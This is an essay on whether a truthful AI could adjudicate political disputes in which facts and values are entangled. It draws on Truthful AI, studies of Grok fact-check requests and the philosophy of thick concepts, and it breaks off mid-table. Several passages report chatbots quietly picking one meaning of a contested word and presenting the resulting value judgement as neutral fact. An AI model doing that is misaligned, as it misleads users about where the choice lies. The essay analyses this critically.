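# Can a truthful AI settle disputes in which facts and values are intertwined?

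## Truthful AI and the case for letting it settle the facts

Truthful AI is artificial intelligence whose statements are true, or false so seldom that people can rely on them. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues gave the idea its present form in *Truthful AI* (2021), where they proposed that society should hold AI systems to a higher standard of truth than it holds people. They worried about deception on a new scale. An article can reach a million readers, but they all see the same words, whereas an AI system can hold a million separate conversations and tell each person the falsehood most likely to convince them. They also hoped that public debate and democratic decisions might improve if people had good grounds to trust what AI systems told them.

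A reliably truthful AI could be useful in politics. People who argue about taxes, vaccines or immigration disagree partly about what a policy will do and partly about whether it is good, fair or worth the risk. The AI might settle what the policy will do and leave citizens to argue about whether it is fair. Whether it could do this, and whether anyone would then have to accept its answer, depends first on what "truthful" means.

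### Truthful, honest and negligent

Evans and colleagues separate two properties that everyday speech runs together. A truthful system states only what is true, whatever it believes. An honest system states only what it believes, whether or not it is true. They add a third term, "undeluded", for a system whose beliefs are all true. In logical form, for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
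- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore also truthful, but honesty alone is not enough. For example, a chatbot that has learned last year's minimum wage and repeats it to a worker who asks is being honest, but it gives the worker the wrong number.

The paper takes no firm position on how to identify a machine's beliefs, but suggests looking for beliefs that predict what the system does when it acts competently and that correspond to the computations behind its behaviour. Researchers may not find such beliefs in every system, which is one reason the paper prefers truthfulness to honesty as a public standard. An outsider can check a statement against the world without looking inside the machine. A standard of honesty also has a loophole, which the paper calls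 "strategic delusion". If training rewards a system for saying something false and punishes it for saying what it does not believe, the system can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood. A network of AI components could also produce a falsehood with no single part to blame for dishonesty, just as a company spokesperson can sincerely repeat what other staff know to be untrue.

Nobody can build a system that is never wrong, so the working standard forbids only negligent falsehoods, which are statements that an AI of its time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. An evaluator first asks whether the statement was too likely to be false, given the setting and the confidence it conveyed. A claim that is more likely true than not can still fail if it was stated as certain. The evaluator then asks whether the system could have known better, given the information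 it had and what AI could understand at the time. Why the system made the statement does not matter. The standard can become stricter as AI improves.

A system can meet this standard and still be wrong, because a false statement isn't negligent if no AI of the day could have spotted the error. It can also meet the standard by saying nothing, which doesn't help someone who wants a political dispute settled. The paper acknowledges that a silent machine would be perfectly truthful, which is why its definition has to be paired with an effort to make systems useful.

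### Four roles in a dispute

An AI system that informs gives the parties facts to use as they like. One that advises also recommends a course of action, such as supporting the increase in the minimum wage, based on what you have told it you care about. One that mediates works on the relationship between the parties, looking for terms or wording that both can live with, regardless of who was right at the start. One that adjudicates rules on the dispute, and the parties are expected to accept the ruling.

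The differences show in what a disappointed party may do next. Anyone can ignore a fact sheet, turn down advice or walk out of a mediation. The loser of an adjudication has to give way, at least on the point at issue, even while thinking the ruling mistaken. (Evans and colleagues use the word differently. Their adjudicators are bodies that hear complaints about statements an AI has made, so the AI is what they judge.)

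People already ask chatbots to settle questions of fact. According to a Pew Research Center survey reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), 49% of US adults now use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. The best record of their use in arguments comes from the social media platform X, where any user can bring Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, into a public thread by typing its name. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, which was 7.6% of all interactions with the two.

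Other teams, using different samples and categories, found higher shares. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, classified 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 and labelled 17.8% of the requests as verification. A further 12.5% were "debate", a category whose sample prompts include "Who is right?" About 38% of the exchanges touched on politics, and four in five requests were replies in an existing thread. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, studied 41,735 English-language interactions from later that year and named the roles that users gave the chatbot. Three of these, Oracle, Advisor and Truth Arbiter, roughly correspond to informing, advising and adjudicating. Users asked Grok, as Truth Arbiter, whether a photograph was real, but also how far colonialism had harmed Africans, which is a much less clear-cut question.

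These users asked for a ruling, but there is little sign that they felt bound by it. Mei and colleagues found that 18.9% of interactions involved a user looking for support for their own side, and 13.5% involved a debate with Grok itself. Some users who disliked its answers called it a captive of the mainstream media, and others called it a servant of Musk. Half of its replies had 20 views or fewer after two days. So users seem to ask Grok to adjudicate, but then treat its answer more as information, or as something to use against the other side.

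This may change as the systems improve. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist best known for a sceptical book about AI, told a journalism conference in October 2026 that chatbots could become what many people treat as a "truth oracle", the default place to settle factual questions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'*, reports that he put the shift about a decade away and compared it to Wikipedia's rise from a suspect reference to a respected one. He called it neither inevitable nor good. His examples were modest, such as who is running for office. In his account, machines cannot settle contested questions, and journalists will still have to work on them. His forecast is therefore good support for using AI to inform people, but much weaker support for using it to judge political disputes.

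Today's chatbots are not yet reliable enough to be called truthful AI, so the case for AI adjudication is about a better system. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, which describes an audit of popular chatbots on questions about emerging news, warns that people trust chatbots more than their reliability justifies. About half of the US adults who get news from chatbots said they had come across information they believed to be inaccurate.

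### What is in dispute about the minimum wage

The claim that the minimum wage should not rise because an increase hurts the low-paid involves at least three questions. The first is how an increase affects jobs and pay, including how many workers earn more, how many lose hours or work, and for how long. The second is what counts as hurt, and the third is whose losses matter more.

Some invented numbers help to keep these apart. Suppose that an increase gives 95 of every 100 low-paid workers another $20 a week, and that the other five lose jobs that paid $350 a week. The 95 gain a total of $1,900 a week and the five lose $1,750, so the group is $150 a week better off. Two people could accept every figure and still disagree about whether the increase hurt the low-paid, because one is thinking of the group's total income and the other of the people who lost their jobs. Even if they agreed that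 it hurt some and helped others, they could disagree about whether a small gain for 95 people can make up for five lost jobs.

People disagree about how much of the real dispute is about facts. In a 1953 essay, the economist Milton Friedman judged that people who disagreed about economic policy mostly shared the same goals but made different predictions. On the minimum wage, for example, he said nearly everyone wanted the low-paid to have a living wage, but they disagreed about whether a legal minimum would achieve it. He thought that advances in positive economics, the study of what is rather than what ought to be, could in principle eliminate such differences. In *Was Friedman Wrong about the Minimum Wage?*, published in a magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, McKenzie (2025) asks why seventy years of research have not ended the debate.

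An older dispute, over the minimum wage, is a counterexample. According to an Econlib essay that draws on the historian Thomas Leonard's work on eugenics and economics in the Progressive Era, early supporters and opponents agreed that a minimum wage would put people out of work. They disagreed about whether that unemployment was good or bad for society. Since they already agreed about the effect on jobs, no finding about it could have settled their dispute.

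Even the effect of minimum wage laws on unemployment is hard to determine. Evans and colleagues list this effect and how common life is in the universe as examples of questions on which people reasonably hold confident but contradictory views, without anyone making an obvious error.

### The separation argument

The case for AI adjudication goes beyond anything that *Truthful AI* proposes. It can be called the separation argument, because it depends on pulling the facts of a dispute away from the values. It has four premises:

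1. The parties can state the factual claims in a dispute apart from the value claims.
2. An investigator can settle those factual claims without making value judgements.
3. A truthful AI would settle them correctly, and the parties would have good reason to believe it.
4. A correct and credible finding is entitled to bind the parties.

If all four hold, a truthful AI may settle the factual part of a political dispute, while questions of value stay with politics. This falls short of rule by machine. Citizens who lost the argument about jobs would have to stop contesting the job figures, but they could still vote for or against the increase.

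A defender of the argument can support each premise. The first can hold despite the word "hurts", because the parties don't have to agree on its meaning before asking about the facts. One party can ask what happens to the total pay of the low-paid, the other can ask how many of them lose their jobs, and the AI can answer both. If the parties still disagree about which answer determines whether the low-paid are hurt, they know that they disagree about a word or about what they value.

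The second premise rests on the idea that how employers respond to a wage increase doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. If five workers in a hundred lose their jobs, that is true for socialists and libertarians alike, and a careful count by either should give the same result. People's politics may well affect how they count, but the defender sees this as an error in the counting and a reason to want a more reliable counter.

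The third premise draws support from what Evans and colleagues call truthfulness amplification, a way to turn a little trust in a system into more. A user who suspects a slanted answer can ask the system, for example, whether a day of independent research would change the user's mind, or whether an outside auditor with a public record would call the conversation misleading. A system that avoids negligent falsehoods cannot answer such questions with a convenient falsehood, and a refusal to answer would itself look suspicious. Both parties to the wage dispute could question the same system this way for as long as they liked, which few human experts would have the patience for. The system could also report easily checked facts that bear on the harder question, such as the result of every survey of economists on the minimum wage.

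This kind of trust has to come from the checking. In *The GPT Oracle* (Fortune, 2026), the anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari argue that people grant chatbots authority partly because nobody can see how they reach their answers, much as people once trusted mysterious oracles. Someone who believes a ruling for that reason may be right, but has no good reason to believe it, and the premise requires one.

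It also requires more than the 2021 standard guarantees. A system can avoid every negligent falsehood about the minimum wage by hedging or declining to answer, and where the evidence is as disputed as it is on jobs, that may be what a truthful system does. *Truthful AI* compares truthfulness to soundness in logic. A sound system of proof never derives anything false, while a complete one can derive everything that is true. An adjudicator also needs a fair amount of completeness, at least on the questions people bring to it. The separation argument therefore has to assume a machine that is both truthful and able to find answers that have escaped economists for decades. A defender can reasonably reply that questions the evidence left undecided in 2021 need not stay undecided, and that better systems will learn more from the same data. This reply will be stronger for some questions than for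 others.

The fourth premise is appealing because it is hard to see what entitles a citizen to go on acting as if a finding were false when it is correct and they have good reason to believe it, particularly when the result is a law that other people must live under. But the premise moves quickly from what someone ought to believe to what they must obey, and people have often accepted that an expert was right without accepting that the expert was in charge. Who controls the AI also matters, and Evans and colleagues themselves warn that political interests could capture the bodies that decide what counts as true.

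The argument is worth taking seriously, even for people who doubt a premise or two, because the gain would be large if it works. When people cannot tell true statements from false ones, they protect themselves by doubting both, and good information is wasted. A source that both sides trusted would end that waste. A chatbot also replies in seconds and in many languages, while professional fact-checkers, as Bobek and colleagues note, struggle with the volume of claims online. If Friedman was right about where policy disagreements come from, agreed predictions would remove a large share of them. Even if he was wrong, agreed predictions would help, because politicians who support the increase could no longer deny the job losses and would have to say openly why they were worth it, while opponents could no longer exaggerate the losses and would need some other reason to oppose it.

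Some of these premises matter more to the case than others. If only the fourth is false, the AI has no right to bind anybody, but it can still inform people, and most of the gains remain. If the third holds for only some questions, the AI should rule on fewer of them. A failure of either of the first two would do more damage. If no one can state or measure the effects of a minimum wage without relying on some judgement about what matters, then even a chatbot that only informs a user who asked about jobs gives an answer that contains such a judgement.

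## Words that describe and judge at the same time

The separation argument starts from the premise that people in a dispute can state its factual claims apart from its value claims. This is easy when a sentence keeps the two in separate clauses, as in "the increase cost 500 jobs, and that was too many". It is harder with "jobs at this wage are exploitative". Someone who says this seems to use one word both to describe how employers treat their workers and to condemn it. If nobody can separate the description from the condemnation, an AI can't rule on whether the jobs are exploitative without making a moral judgement.

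### Thick, thin and loaded words

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the name "thick concepts" to ideas that both describe and evaluate, such as courage, brutality and treachery. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he described them as both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Whether a soldier was cowardly depends on facts such as how much danger he faced and whether he ran from it. If he was cowardly, that usually gives other people a reason not to act as he did.

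Thin concepts such as good, wrong and ought evaluate but describe very little. Calling an act wrong tells us almost nothing about what happened, whereas calling it selfish tells us that someone put their own interests ahead of others'. Many political words fall in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Samuel Scheffler pointed out that "just", "fair", "rights" and "well-being" have more descriptive content than "good" but less than "cruel", and he suspected that dividing concepts into thick and thin was too crude.

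Loaded words have a purely descriptive meaning, and the praise or blame comes from the way people habitually use them. In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen give "sunny" as an example of an adjective that people merely associate with good things. A farmer can call the fifth week of a drought sunny without praising it. An AI could restate a claim that contains a loaded word by keeping the description and dropping the tone. Simon Blackburn, a philosopher who thinks that description and attitude can always be separated, has argued that supposedly thick words are all merely loaded. If he is right, "exploitative" should pose no special difficulty for an AI.

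### Whether facts alone can make something rude

Many philosophers follow David Hume in holding that purely descriptive statements never entail an evaluation. In 1958 Philippa Foot offered the word "rude" as a counterexample:

- The remark caused offence by indicating a lack of respect.
- So the remark was rude.

Foot thought that nobody could consistently accept certain factual descriptions of a remark and deny that it was rude. Calling a remark rude also condemns it, so a condemnation seems to follow from plain facts.

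If "exploitative" worked the same way, AI could settle more disputes than defenders of AI adjudication ask it to. An AI that established how an employer treated its workers could deduce that the jobs were exploitative, so what looked like a question of value would be a question of fact.

R. M. Hare replied that this kind of reasoning proves too much. His own example was an ethnic slur, but the argument also works with a word whose moral outlook many people reject, such as "lewd":

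- The dance was an overt sexual display.
- So the dance was lewd.
- So the dance was bad in a way.

Plenty of people would accept the description and see nothing bad about the dance, without contradicting themselves. On Hare's view, the description commits them, at most, to calling the dance "lewd" in a neutral sense, which they could mark with scare quotes or a tone of voice. The same would then apply to "rude".

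Foot answered people who avoid a word in this way by comparing them to someone who dislikes the word "prune" and insists on "dried plum". The fruit is still a prune. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* (2016) points out that a reply like Hare's shows that some speakers would refuse to use the word, but not that the dance wasn't lewd.

An employer might likewise accept every fact about a job and still refuse to call it exploitative. He may be avoiding a word that fits, like the person who won't say "prune", or rejecting the moral outlook behind the word, like the person who won't say "lewd". More facts about the job won't show which, because he already accepts them all. The answer depends on whether condemnation is part of what "exploitative" means.

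### McDowell's outsider

Foot needed only some facts that are enough to make a remark rude. A neutral restatement needs more than that, since it must fit everything that the original word fits and nothing else. John McDowell argued in 1981 that no such restatement exists. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a thick word's meaning splits into a neutral description, which by itself determines what the word applies to, and an attitude of approval or disapproval.
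2. Then someone who grasped the description could predict how people would apply the word to new cases without understanding the attitude.
3. But an outsider who didn't understand the attitude could not predict this.
4. So the meaning does not split in this way.

Someone with no feeling for the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" might study a hundred cases that a religious community has labelled chaste or unchaste, and then have to classify a widow who remarries after a month. McDowell's supporters doubt that she could classify the widow by looking for morally neutral similarities with the earlier cases. Williams agreed. He thought that an anthropologist could learn to use the word without sharing the community's values, but would have to imagine holding them.

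The underlying claim, which philosophers call shapelessness, is that the things a thick word applies to have nothing in common except from an evaluative point of view. Cruel acts include beating a dog, ignoring a lonely child and telling a dying man an unwelcome truth, and it is hard to say what they have in common without relying on the idea of cruelty.

If McDowell is right, an AI can't restate "jobs at this wage are exploitative" in neutral words that mean the same thing. It might try "these employers pay workers less than half of what their work brings in". But that could be true of a club that pays a footballer millions, and nobody thinks he is exploited. It could also miss a farm that holds its workers' passports, if the farm makes little money and pays them most of what their work brings in. The AI could add conditions to deal with both cases, but on McDowell's view it would need to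 understand what is bad about exploitation to know which conditions to add.

A language model is an unusual outsider, because it has learned from enormous amounts of text by people who use the word "exploitative". It might predict their next use of the word very well. That alone wouldn't refute McDowell, since the model could have learned the pattern of moral judgement along with the word. To refute him, someone would have to state in neutral terms the pattern the model had learned.

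### Replies from those who separate the two parts

Hare accepted that a neutral description determines what a thick word applies to, but he thought the outsider could notice what the old cases had in common and extend the pattern to new ones. The Internet Encyclopedia calls the neutral concept she would learn "des-chaste". McDowell's followers answer that the similarities she needs are evaluative, so the dispute depends on whether shapelessness is true, and neither side has proved its case. If Hare is right, an AI could find a neutral equivalent for "exploitative", even if English has no single word for it.

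Other philosophers keep description and evaluation separate but let the evaluation help determine what the word applies to. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka analyse "distributively just" as meaning, roughly, that a distribution is good and has certain features, which the word doesn't specify, that make any distribution with them good. An outsider who knows the word is about distributions still can't apply it as its users do until she learns which features they think good. This answers McDowell, but it doesn't give an AI a neutral synonym. The AI could only report that the speaker thinks something about how these jobs treat workers makes the jobs bad, and ask what it is. That would restate the claim fairly, but the AI would have nothing to check until the speaker answered.

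Blackburn adds that description and judgement need to be separable so that people can criticise how others combine them. In his example, men who call adult women "cute" are admiring an infantile and unthreatening appearance. A critic wants to say that the appearance may be there but doesn't deserve admiration, and Blackburn thinks she couldn't say this if the description and the admiration couldn't be separated. He also notes that "frugal", normally a compliment, becomes a criticism of someone whose main job is to provide hospitality. On his view, an AI can restate a claim by describing what the speaker is reacting to and leaving out the reaction.

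Pekka Väyrynen, who also wrote the Stanford entry, argues that the evaluation comes from how people use thick words rather than from what the words mean. On his view, someone who calls a show lewd is mainly saying what kind of show it is, and takes for granted that such shows are bad. His evidence is that people who reject the values behind a word like "chaste" are just as reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or ask "Is Isolde chaste?" as they are to say "Isolde is chaste". If the approval were simply part of what "Isolde is chaste" asserts, it should disappear when someone denies the sentence or turns it into a question. Brent Kyle, who thinks the evaluation does belong to the meaning, explains the reluctance differently. On his account, people who see nothing good in sexual restraint as such believe that nothing is chaste, so they avoid sentences that treat chastity as possible.

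On Väyrynen's view, an AI can restate the claim neutrally, because the judgement plays no part in making the sentence true. But if the AI answers "No, these jobs are not exploitative", it still suggests that employers can deserve condemnation for how they pay willing workers, even if these employers don't. A libertarian who rejects that idea would object to the "no" almost as much as to a "yes". To avoid taking a position, the AI would have to answer without the word "exploitative".

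### Whether speakers can take the judgement back

These arguments rely heavily on philosophers' sense of what sounds contradictory. In *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive* (2021), Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter tested whether ordinary speakers share that sense. For their main experiment, they analysed answers from 779 native English speakers. Participants read, for example, that Sally had called Amy's behaviour rude but added that she wasn't saying anything negative about it. They rated whether Sally had contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes).

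Two kinds of sentence serve as comparisons for interpreting the scores. Calling something a couch and denying that it is furniture is a contradiction, because being furniture is part of what "couch" means. Saying that Zoe ate some of the cookies and adding that she may have eaten them all is not a contradiction, because "some" only suggests "not all". Each participant saw only one kind of sentence.

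| What the speaker took back | Example | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a word's meaning | A couch, but not furniture | 7.33 |
| Judgement in a negative word, about behaviour | Rude, but nothing negative | 7.29 |
| Judgement in a negative word, about character | Rude, but nothing negative | 7.21 |
| Judgement in a positive word, about character | Friendly, but nothing positive | 6.22 |
| Judgement in a positive word, about behaviour | Friendly, but nothing positive | 5.98 |
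| A hint that holds in most settings | Some of the cookies, but maybe all | 3.04 |
| A hint that depends on the setting | Good-value chocolate, but no suggestion to buy it | 2.70 |

The judgement in a thick word therefore behaved much more like part of its meaning than like a hint. For negative words, the ratings did not differ significantly from those for outright contradictions. Calling behaviour cruel while denying any criticism was rated more contradictory (8.05) than calling something a lake while denying that it was made of water (6.10). The rating for "honest" was 5.12, close to the middle of the scale.

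This counts against the view that the judgement is only a conversational hint, but it doesn't settle the whole debate. Speakers also find it hard to take back what they presuppose. "I regret joining the party, but I never joined" sounds absurd, even though many linguists think the first half presupposes the joining rather than asserting it. Väyrynen rests much of his case on words tied to religion and sexual morality, which Willemsen and Reuter left out because many people don't share the values behind them.

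The high scores for negative words may also have a social cause. In an earlier study of 205 people, Willemsen and Reuter (2020), in *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, found the same gap, with negative words scoring 7.17 and positive ones 5.81. The negative words weren't stronger, since other participants rated the positive ones as more intense. But people agreed more firmly that a speaker who meant nothing negative should not have used a negative word (6.9 out of 9, against 5.8 for positive words). Some participants may therefore have been objecting to Sally's carelessness with someone's reputation rather than to a contradiction in her words. Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022), in *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, also found the gap with "good" and "bad". Those words contain hardly any description to separate from the judgment, so the gap probably reveals little about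 how thick words combine the two.

For an AI, whether a disclaimer works matters more than why. In *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) tested a strong disclaimer on 700 people. The speaker insisted on using the word "in a fully neutral way". With positive thick words, the average contradiction rating was 4.90, but few people chose the middle of the scale, and most found the statement either perfectly consistent or flatly contradictory. With negative thick words, the average stayed well above the midpoint. An AI that wrote "exploitative, in a neutral sense" would probably fail to convince many readers that it meant no criticism.

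The same method gives a similar result for "discrimination", an important word in politics. Some political theorists use it neutrally, for any differential treatment of social groups. Willemsen, Degn and colleagues (2024), in *Wrongful discrimination*, asked 1,256 people about policies and behaviour that a speaker called discriminatory but not morally wrong. The average contradiction rating was 6.00, compared with 2.46 when the speaker said "selective" instead. The result was less clear in an earlier experiment by the same team, where one version of the sentence averaged 5.05, almost exactly the midpoint.

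The word "discrimination" seems to have acquired its disapproving sense gradually. In 1846 a reviewer could praise a writer's "nice discrimination". From the 1860s people often wrote of "unjust discrimination", which suggests that the noun still needed an adjective to express disapproval. By the 1930s that phrase was in decline and "racial discrimination" was taking over, apparently because the noun had come to express disapproval by itself. So a vocabulary that is neutral today may not stay neutral. An AI also can't just replace "discriminatory" with "selective", because "selective" also describes a company that hires only qualified welders, which people don't object to.

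### What is left when the word is banned

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test that doesn't require a synonym for the disputed word. The parties stop using the word and try to find a sentence that they still disagree about and that was part of their original dispute. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably only about the word. Otherwise, they should argue about that sentence instead.

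Suppose Ana says that warehouse jobs paying $11 an hour are exploitative, and Ben says they aren't. They agree to stop using the word and similar terms such as "taking advantage". Ana explains that each worker brings in $18 an hour after costs other than wages, and that the next-best job in town pays $9. The conversation could now go several ways.

Ben might reply that the workers bring in only $12. Then he and Ana disagree about a fact, and an AI with access to the firm's accounts could help. Or he might accept her figures and explain that, to him, an exploitative employer is one who tricks or threatens people. Ana never thought that this employer did so, and both think that the firm should pay more, so they disagree only about what "exploitative" means.

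In the hardest version, Ben accepts the figures but sees nothing wrong, because the workers earn $2 an hour more than they could elsewhere. Ana thinks it wrong for the firm to keep $7 of every $18 just because the workers have nowhere better to go. They could ban "wrong" as well and talk about what the firm owes or ought to do, but they would soon run out of simpler words. Chalmers thinks some disputes reach "bedrock", where the parties have no vocabulary more basic to turn to and still seem to disagree about something real, and he takes the moral "ought" to be a plausible example.

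This is the best support for the first premise of the separation argument. Even if McDowell is right that exploitative acts share no neutral pattern, Ana and Ben need only neutral statements about this warehouse, such as what it earns, what it pays and what else its workers could do. An AI could help them find those statements by asking each of them, as often as necessary, what they meant.

The method takes effort, though, and people tend to go back to using thick words. Ana may say that the workers have no decent alternative. If Ben asks her to drop "decent", she can say that no job within an hour's travel pays more than $9, which an AI can check. But she may feel that this leaves out unpredictable shifts or a bullying foreman, and that she has replaced her complaint with one that is easier to measure. The facts an AI can state neutrally are therefore only as relevant as the questions the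 parties ask, and the choice of what to measure can favour one side.

### Arguing about what a word should mean

Chalmers's test can make a dispute look emptier than it is. When sports fans argued about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes, they could agree about every race he had run. Some used "athlete" to include horses and others didn't, so each side may have spoken truly by its own use of the word. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), David Plunkett and Tim Sundell take this case from the philosopher Peter Ludlow and argue that the fans still disagree about how people should use the word. They call this metalinguistic negotiation and think many moral and political disputes involve it.

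Such arguments are worth having when applying the word has consequences. Calling someone an athlete honours them, and calling a job exploitative can lead to boycotts or legal penalties. Suppose a city refuses contracts to any firm whose jobs are exploitative. Ana wants the word to cover low pay that workers accept because they have no better option, while Ben wants to limit it to fraud and threats. Even if they agreed about everything else, the meaning they chose would determine whether the warehouse lost its contract.

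One objection is that people in such disputes rarely think they are arguing about words. Ana would say she is talking about the jobs. Plunkett and Sundell reply that speakers can negotiate over a word without realising it, just as they can follow grammar rules they couldn't state. This makes their account hard to test on any single conversation. A simpler explanation also remains possible, that Ana and Ben share a meaning and one of them is mistaken about the warehouse. An AI would have to find out which kind of disagreement this was before it could say anything useful. If Ana and Ben were negotiating over the word, it could explain how each usage would affect firms and workers, but it couldn't determine from the facts about the warehouse which usage the city should adopt.

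Some of these negotiations may never end. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie discussed ideas such as art, democracy and social justice, which people understand differently while each claiming to be right. On his account, such a concept names something people value that has several parts, which they can reasonably rank in different ways. One person judges how democratic a country is mainly by whether voters can remove the government, while another cares more about equality or how much ordinary citizens take part. New circumstances can also change how people understand the concept. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and defends that use against theirs.

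Critics have asked whether the parties simply use one name for different concepts. Gallie answered that they look back to a shared example or tradition, which each claims to carry on best. He also thought that the competition could improve everyone's understanding, and that people could have good reasons for changing sides even though no argument would convince everybody. If he was right, an AI that announced the correct definition of democracy would be joining the dispute rather than settling it, and people who deferred to the AI might give up a debate that was improving their understanding.

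Not every thick word is contested in this way. Hardly anyone argues about what "cruel" should mean when a man tortures a cat. But "exploitative" and "fair wage" seem to fit Gallie's description fairly well, because employers, unions and economists give different weight to consent, need and the division of profits.

### When a language model picks one meaning

Chatbots often answer such questions without mentioning that the word has more than one meaning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how a language model settles on one of a word's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out its meaning. The paper covers words with several distinct meanings, such as "harmful", which could refer to physical or emotional harm, and vague words with one meaning but no sharp boundary, such as "tall".

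Gur-Arieh and her co-authors trace the problem to how companies build and use these systems. Training tends to reward a single confident answer and to penalise hedging. Developers then put the model into a chat window designed for one question and one reply, or into software that accepts only a label such as "allowed" or "prohibited". A user's prompt never specifies everything, so the model fills the gap with whatever its training made most salient. The reply is fluent and assured, and the user may mistake a choice between meanings for a finding of fact. They call this last step "normative smuggling", because a value judgement reaches the user as neutral information.

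Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an American insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT, to test the word's ordinary meaning. ChatGPT produced a tidy explanation of why it could count, although other prompts produced the opposite answer. Critics of such experiments mostly worry that the answers are unreliable, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to the assumption that there was one correct answer. A judge would normally compare the competing definitions and give public reasons for choosing one, and the losing side could appeal the decision.

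A manager who asks an AI which applicant is most "qualified" could mean the most productive, the best leader or the best fit for the team, but the AI may answer with only a name. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that depicted "sex acts", because a new law prohibited such books. A yes or no answer about a borderline book such as the Bible hides that it is borderline.

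Making the models agree would not solve this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues, in which several AI judges applied the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. The judges disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what would benefit humanity. The experimenters treated the disagreement as a fault and proposed more precise rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that the principle allows several reasonable readings. They think unanimous judges might have been worse, because users would have seen no sign that a choice existed.

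People also pick one meaning and ignore the others. Gur-Arieh and her co-authors think AI makes this more serious because one system answers so many people, users tend to treat its output as final, and there is no procedure for appeal. They suggest only tentatively that users treat the output as final, and Mei and colleagues found that some users on X argue with Grok instead of accepting its answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* defines and illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often models behave this way, and it notes that some chatbots already offer alternatives when users ask them to rewrite a text.

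They also accept that a model often has to choose a meaning to be useful. They set aside words whose context makes one sense clearly right, such as "bank" in a question about mortgages, and object to a choice only when it does harm, for instance by hiding an option the user would have wanted to consider. A choice should also be harmless when every reasonable reading leads to the same answer. Someone who asks whether $50 an hour is above the US minimum wage could mean the federal minimum or a state's, but the answer is yes either way.

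Ana and Ben's question about the warehouse is different because the choice of meaning decides who wins. The answer is yes if "exploitative" covers any employer who profits from workers' lack of alternatives, and no if it requires fraud or threats. The ban on negligent falsehoods gives them little protection, since either answer is true in a sense that people use. A perfectly truthful AI could therefore decide their dispute by picking a definition, without either of them noticing.

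## How choices of measure and method shape a factual finding

Ana and Ben could drop the word "exploitative" and ask instead whether a higher minimum wage would reduce poverty. Before an AI could settle this question by measurement, somebody would have to decide who counts as poor and choose a statistical method for estimating how much of any change in poverty the wage increase caused. If either choice depends on values, then the second premise of the separation argument, that an investigator can settle factual claims without making value judgements, is doubtful.

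### Mixed claims

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical hypothesis a "mixed claim" if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes lower well-being" is an example. Suppose that people with long commutes are less satisfied with their lives, but keep choosing the commute because it gets them a bigger house. A researcher who defines well-being as life satisfaction will find that commuting lowers it, while one who defines it as getting what one chooses will find that it doesn't. Their findings differ because they disagree about what it is for a life to go well, not because either measured badly.

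Values also influence which topics researchers study and how much evidence they demand before accepting a claim. In her essay *Value-Added Science*, published by the London School of Economics, Alexandrova distinguishes mixed claims from these more familiar cases. More evidence would make the two commuting researchers surer of their figures, but it wouldn't show which figure measures well-being.

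In 1961, the philosopher Ernest Nagel suggested a way to separate fact from value in such claims. A physiologist who calls an animal anaemic is reporting that its blood falls short of a known standard, and doesn't have to say whether that is bad. Likewise, the commuting researchers could say that commuting lowers well-being if well-being means life satisfaction, and let other people decide whether it does. A truthful AI could do the same with any mixed claim, so this is the obvious reply for a defender of the second premise.

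Alexandrova would regulate mixed claims in science rather than remove them. People pay for research on well-being because they want to know what makes lives go better, and a finding about questionnaire scores helps them only if the scores reflect that. She wants researchers to state the value judgement behind a measure, check whether people dispute it, and consult those whom the findings will affect. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, a post about her book, she adds that researchers can do legitimate work without discovering what well-being really is, as long as they make their value judgements openly and include the relevant parties.

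It is hard to know when this remedy applies. Suppose that five workers lose their jobs after a wage increase and two of them stop looking for work. Official statistics usually count people as unemployed only if they have looked for work recently, so the official count rises by only three. That rule could be a technical convention or a judgement that people who stop looking matter less. If every such rule presupposes a value, then nearly all claims in social science are mixed, and calling a claim mixed is little help in deciding what to regulate.

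Consultation requires someone to decide whom to invite, and the people who come may not agree. A new poverty measure, for example, affects people on low incomes, but also the taxpayers who fund their benefits and the families just above the line. These problems matter less for a hospital choosing a questionnaire for its patients than for a national dispute, where the parties are fighting partly because they want different things measured. Alexandrova's advice would still improve an AI's answer in such a dispute by bringing the value judgement into the open, but it wouldn't always produce a measure that both sides accept.

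### Whether poverty rose or fell

Imagine a country of five people whose incomes are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Ten years later, their incomes are 16, 26, 60, 80 and 100, and prices haven't changed. Everyone is better off. An AI with perfect records has to say what happened to poverty.

| Poverty line | Poor at the start | Poor ten years later |
|---|---|---|
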